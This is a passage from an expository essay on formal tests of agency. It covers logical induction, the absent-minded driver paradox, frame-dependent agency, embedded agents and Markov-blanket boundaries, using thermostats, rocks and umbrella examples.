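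Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard in 2016 that does require progress. Each day, their reasoner sets prices for tickets that pay £1 if a given mathematical claim is true, while a separate process slowly proves more claims. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices at limited risk. Its prices then converge to consistent probabilities, and it learns patterns long before it sees the proofs. For example, if no efficient method can predict which of a series of remote digits of π are sevens, the prices of tickets on those digits being sevens approach 10p.

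The logical induction standard excludes some systems that Bayes' rule allows. A rock that we read as pricing every claim at 50p forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader could keep buying tickets on claims that already have proofs. But an observer who may interpret the rock freely can still make it count as one, by using its age in days to look up the prices of a real logical inductor. The standard also concerns only the infinite long run. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so no finite record can show that a system isn't one. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is much too slow to use.

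Logical induction leaves out goals, but Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer included choices in their 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. Competing hypotheses also specify options and predict rewards. Roughly, the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, and it must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

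The theory excludes Leike and Hutter's dogmatic predictor of digits because the agent would never test a hypothesis that promises more than it earns. Such a hypothesis could recommend guessing by coin toss and promise 0.45 each time. However, the observer has to know what the rewards are to apply the theory. If staying still earns the maximum reward, the rock meets the theory's criterion because it has nothing to learn.

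### The absent-minded driver

Limits on memory can make it best to act at random. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver in a bar planning the journey home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember having passed one.

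A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. If the driver continues with probability $q$ at each exit, the chance of reaching home is $q(1-q)$ and the chance of ending up at the motel is $q^2$. The expected payoff is

$$4q(1-q)+q^2=4q-3q^2.$$

The slope of this curve, $4-6q$, is zero at $q=2/3$, where the expected payoff is 4/3. To achieve this, the driver has to randomise afresh at each exit, because tossing a coin in the bar to choose between always turning off and always continuing can't yield more than 1. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that every problem of this type amounts to maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities.

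Piccione and Rubinstein found the example paradoxical because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan on the road. Someone who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two journeys in three. On reaching an exit, the driver should therefore think it is the first with probability 0.6. If the driver now chooses a new $q$ for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

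$$0.6\,(4q-3q^2)+0.4\,(4-3q),$$

which is highest at $q=1/3$. The driver would want to turn off twice as often as planned, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. The driver controls only what happens at the current exit and should take the behaviour at the other one as given. Turning off now is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to change the plan. This reply seems right, since a driver who can't remember a new plan can't carry it from one exit to the next.

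In McGregor and colleagues' simpler version, where the driver succeeds only by turning off at the second exit, the best policy without memory is to turn off at each exit with probability 1/2. But the beliefs we attribute to a driver who follows this policy don't update properly. After the driver has passed one exit, the updated problem is to turn off at the next, and a driver who always turns off would be certain to succeed. This driver still turns off only half the time, so the policy is not optimal for the updated problem.

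McGregor and colleagues trace the failure to the lack of a property they call closure under splicing. An agent has this property if it can follow one permitted policy up to a certain point and then switch to any other permitted policy. For such an agent, as for one without limits, a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal afterwards. Drivers without memory can't switch, because "continue once, then turn off" requires them to know whether they have already continued.

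Their overview states that the driver's policy has no attribution that updates in their modified Bayesian way. The proof in the companion paper shows only that the driver's own problem fails as an attribution. The policy also fits the belief that nothing the driver does makes any difference, and this belief does update in that way, so the finding is better read as being about attributions that explain something.

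The problem also arises for deterministic machines that have some memory. McGregor and colleagues describe one with a fixed number of memory states that has to make a special opening move and then copy each input. It needs one of its states for the opening move, so it can't copy every input correctly. After the opening, a machine of the same size that hardly ever made that move would do better. When memory is limited, requiring Bayesian updating therefore excludes real planners along with the systems it was meant to exclude.

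### Whether fixed limits remove trivial attributions

McGregor and colleagues hope that limits on computation will help to separate good attributions from trivial ones. Evidence for the limits would have to come from something other than the behaviour they are meant to excuse, such as an inspection of the hardware. Such evidence is easier to get for software than for people. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that where forgetting matters for an AI agent, it is clear what the agent will and won't remember.

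Even so, specifying a system's limits doesn't by itself rule out the trivial attributions. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues can construct an environment in which it does better than every other policy, so it still does better than whichever policies remain after the limits exclude some. The restrictions would have to apply to the attributed beliefs and goals as well, as Kosoy's do. Requiring these to fit in the system's memory wouldn't be enough, because "do exactly what this program does" takes up little more room than the program, which the system already holds.

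Fixed limits are more useful for judging mistakes. Nobody could describe a rock as a chess player that always runs out of time after finding that it has nothing to compute with. Changing the limits also gives the observer a test. In Ortega and Braun's theory, more time to think should increase $\beta$ and leave the utilities alone. For an agent with no initial habits,

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=\beta\,\bigl[U(a)-U(b)\bigr].$$

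Given the newcomer's utilities, the log odds of choosing the sound umbrella over the leaky one should be about twice the log odds of choosing the sound umbrella over none, whether the newcomer has a second or a minute to decide. An observer who estimates the utilities under one time limit can therefore be proved wrong by choices made under another. A chess program that searches ahead should play better with more time, but a lookup table will make the same moves unless it has separate entries for each time limit.

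The thermostat does well by this standard. With two readings and two settings, its hardware can follow only four fixed rules, and it follows the one that best keeps the room at the right temperature. But a rule picked at random would have a one in four chance of being the best. A chess program that outplays nearly every other program its computer could run has passed a much harder test, even if it sometimes blunders.

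## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

A test for agency can start only after somebody has picked out a system and listed its inputs and outputs. For most objects there are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can lead to different results.

In the earlier example of the thermostat connected to an air conditioner, the owner might call an engineer, who rewires it the next day. Whether the system adapts depends on what we count as part of it.

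| What the system includes | Its inputs | Its outputs | When an air conditioner replaces the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Switch setting | The environment changes and the system doesn't adapt |
| Thermostat and heater | Room temperature | Heat | The system itself changes, so the test doesn't apply |
| Thermostat and engineer | Room temperature, telephone calls | Switch setting, new wiring | The environment changes and the system adapts |

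Kosoy's measure is just as sensitive to where we draw the agent's boundary. A thermostat alone must score low because its two rules are so short, but a system that includes an engineer doesn't have this limit.

An observer can test whether the engineer or the thermostat is responsible for the adaptation by removing one at a time. The system stops adapting without the engineer, but the engineer can still adapt to other equipment without the thermostat, so the observer should credit the engineer. This method fails when parts can replace one another. If two engineers are on call, the system still adapts when either one is removed, so the observer would credit neither.

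Whether the environment changes can depend on where the boundary is drawn. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) studies several learners in a game with fixed rules. Each learner's environment includes the other learners, so it changes as they learn. Suppose the newcomer shares one umbrella with a housemate, who at first takes it on 20 per cent of mornings and later on 60 per cent. The newcomer's chance of finding it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but an observer who treats the two people as one system sees no change in their surroundings.

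### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without making choices of this kind. They start from the definition in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009), which requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be an active source of what happens between them, and to regulate this activity by some goal or norm. Abel and colleagues split the last requirement in two, which gives four conditions: individuality, source of action, normativity and adaptivity. To apply them, an observer must choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and a standard for what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary.

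Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the problem of individuality, since we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the world. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that shrinks the picture from a video game before choosing a move. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. The program's behavior and expected reward are the same either way, but the best possible policy can differ.

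Suppose a notice by the newcomer's door gives a forecast that is always right, but the newcomer has lost their glasses and sees only a blur. The chance of rain is 0.58, and the newcomer always takes the umbrella, for a utility of 5. If we place the newcomer's eyes outside the boundary, the input is a blur and this policy is optimal. If we place them inside, the input is the notice itself, and the best policy is to take the umbrella only when the notice forecasts rain. That policy has an expected utility of 0.58 × 5 + 0.42 × 10 = 7.1. Whether the newcomer is Bayes-optimal therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. The choice isn't arbitrary if we know what we want to find out, and if we want to judge the newcomer's reasoning, we should leave the eyes outside.

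The source of an action is hard to identify physically. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that falling off a cliff and diving from it differ for only a split second, after which gravity determines the motion in both cases. Abel and colleagues argue that the source we identify depends on the causal variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their own method. For example, a diagram that contained only the position of the mouse on the ice would contain no decision. This premise seems the weakest of the four. Using too few variables can hide an agent, but it doesn't show that no agent exists, and an experimenter can add the missing variables and look again.

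The premise about goals is much stronger, because we can ascribe a trivial goal to anything. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which we could describe as wanting that temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that the norm must come from the system itself. A bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming towards food, and it can fail. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease serve no such norm, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting. This standard doesn't depend on an observer's interests, but it would exclude a chess program, which does nothing to sustain itself and gets its goal from its programmers.

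Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the policy counts. So whether a system is adaptive is a matter of fact only once we specify what it adapts to.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. But a fact can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both facts hold regardless of anyone's opinion.

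Kagan and colleagues' alternative also depends on a frame. They require that an agent's rule for transforming its inputs change as a result of the system's past activity. The umbrella counter can pass or fail, depending on whether we treat its reading as part of the rule or as a memory that a fixed rule uses. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in their lowest class, which has no memory, but they put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in the class above. One way to reconcile these entries is to suppose the higher one includes the room.

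Barandiaran and colleagues have a deeper objection to letting observers set the boundary. If an agent is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then that observer needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must define its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane. The regress is a problem for a theory of what makes something an individual, but less so for a test of whether something is an agent, because an observer can draw a line around a thermostat without anyone first drawing a line around the observer.

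The argument shows that a test must state its frame, but not that all frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues claim only that different frames give different answers in some or most cases. A human being, for example, might count as an agent in every frame that anyone had a reason to use. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible guide to choosing a frame, but they leave the question open.

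### Agents inside the world they model

Choosing between boundaries is still fairly easy if each one clearly separates the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to describe how that separation can fail. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his mind. Nothing in the game can alter him. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy, the other character, lives in the real world and is made of the same material as everything around her.

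Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. Her hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, and many of the usual guarantees about Bayesian learning no longer apply.

An agent's environment may contain copies of the agent. Suppose two robots run the same program and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If we draw the boundary around one robot and hold the other's choice fixed, defecting is always better. If we draw it around both, they must make the same choice, so cooperating is better. A program that cooperates is therefore optimal under the second boundary but not the first.

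An embedded agent may also be able to predict its own actions, which makes it hard to compare those actions with the alternatives. If it is certain that it won't take an action, calculating its expected utility conditional on that action requires dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that knows its own code and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring. If it proved the statement "taking the five brings $5, and taking the ten brings nothing", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the ten, and in logic anything follows from the false assumption that it does. Löb's theorem implies that if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then we can prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five.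 As with a dogmatic prior, the program never takes the action that would reveal its mistake.

Many tests of agency put the same policy into different environments, but when an agent is embedded in its environment, it is unclear what counts as the same policy. A rock stays still on level ground but rolls on a steep slope. We could say that the slope changed the rock's policy, or that the policy always included rolling on slopes. A chess program on an overheating laptop may search fewer moves. If we count heat as an input, the program's policy includes the physics of its processor, and if we don't, the same program has different policies in hot and cold rooms.

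The difficulty is greatest when the environment can read or rewrite the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that for any such agent, some environment detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

### Beliefs about a different world

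Wentworth's glider program has the opposite problem. It tries to make gliders in the Game of Life, but it is connected to a light sensor and a motor in an office. Its inputs and outputs are clear, but its beliefs don't seem to be about anything around it. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth explains that the wiring ties some of the model's variables to the sensor and the motor. The rest are latent variables, which aren't guaranteed to correspond to anything real. Wentworth compares the program's gliders to the spirits that some people believe in. Latent variables matter because goals usually concern them; for example, people want their spouses to be happy, not just to look happy.

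If a definition required beliefs about the real surroundings, we could turn this program into a Bayesian agent by connecting it to a computer running the Game of Life, and turn it back by unplugging it, without changing how it reasons. Requiring only that the program would do well in some environment seems better, but every deterministic policy meets that requirement. A compromise, in the spirit of Kosoy's measure, is to require that the environment have a much shorter description than the policy. The Game of Life has only a few rules, so the program could qualify, whereas a table of random motor movements would usually need an environment about as complicated as itself. An observer in the office would still have to guess which environment to try.

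### Looking for the boundary in the world itself

Supporters of the free energy principle look for a boundary in the statistics of the world. Let $\mu$ be what happens inside a boundary, $\eta$ what happens outside, and $b$ what happens at the boundary itself. The boundary is a Markov blanket, according to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), if

$$P(\eta,\mu\mid b)=P(\eta\mid b)\,P(\mu\mid b).$$

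For example, suppose the weather affects the air in a sealed room only through the temperature of the walls. Someone with a full record of that temperature could then learn nothing more about the air from the weather.

A rock's surface can meet the Markov blanket condition, so the condition isn't enough to identify an agent. It also allows more than one boundary in the same system. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes blankets around individual cells and around the whole organism that contains them. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) acknowledges that a researcher who models an organism or a robot in this way has to design the blanket.

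Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, think the literature confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, so anyone who wants real boundaries needs further assumptions, and the case for those boundaries depends mostly on them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, defend the middle position that a blanket in a model can usefully approximate a real boundary. They suggest adding features such as the way living things produce their own boundaries. This is sensible, but they largely concede that the mathematics is not enough, since the added features would then help to identify the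 boundary.

Moving boundaries cause another difficulty. Critics have offered flames and organisms as counterexamples because they constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that blankets can move and change over time. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that a method applied to one moment at a time can't always track an object's identity from one moment to the next. If two gliders collide and one emerges, the method doesn't determine whether it is either of the originals.

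Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. To measure this, we divide a pattern $x$ into parts $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and calculate

$$\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_k)}.$$

The pattern's score is the lowest value that any division gives. Suppose nobody touches two light switches, and each is equally likely to be on or off. The pattern "the left switch is on today and tomorrow" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts, so it scores $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = \log_2 2$, or 1 bit. The pattern "both switches are on today and tomorrow" scores 0, because dividing it into left and right gives 1/4 in both the numerator and the denominator, so the switches correctly count as two things.

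Biehl doesn't define goals and accepts that soap bubbles also pass. Rocks should pass for the same reason. The measure may not settle the dispute over the thermostat either, because a running heater makes a warm room more probable, so the heater and the room together can also form a pattern with a positive score. Calculating the score for a large system requires major approximations.

Orseau and Ring avoid the need for a lasting boundary. In their theory, the environment itself carries out the agent's computation. A designer chooses the agent's initial state, $\pi_1$, from those that take at most a certain number of bits to describe. The environment's laws, $\rho$, then determine the probability of each later state $\pi_t$, and the value of a sequence of states is

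$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ sets how much turn $t$ counts. The best agent is the initial state with the highest value.

In one example, the agent starts as a square of cells in the Game of Life. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside could destroy the heart, so the best initial square might need to detect and avoid them. After the first step, the agent may drift away from its original cells or blend into its surroundings. The later states $\pi_t$ then represent only whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates.

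This makes it clear what it means to compare the same agent in different environments, since we can place the same initial cells in each. But the theory ranks designs and doesn't find agents in a world that already exists, and somebody still has to choose the initial square and the utility function. The theory can also give a high score to something as inert as a rock. A block of four live cells never changes if nothing disturbs it, so if the heart is such a block and no gliders ever arrive, an initial square containing only that block gets the highest possible score.
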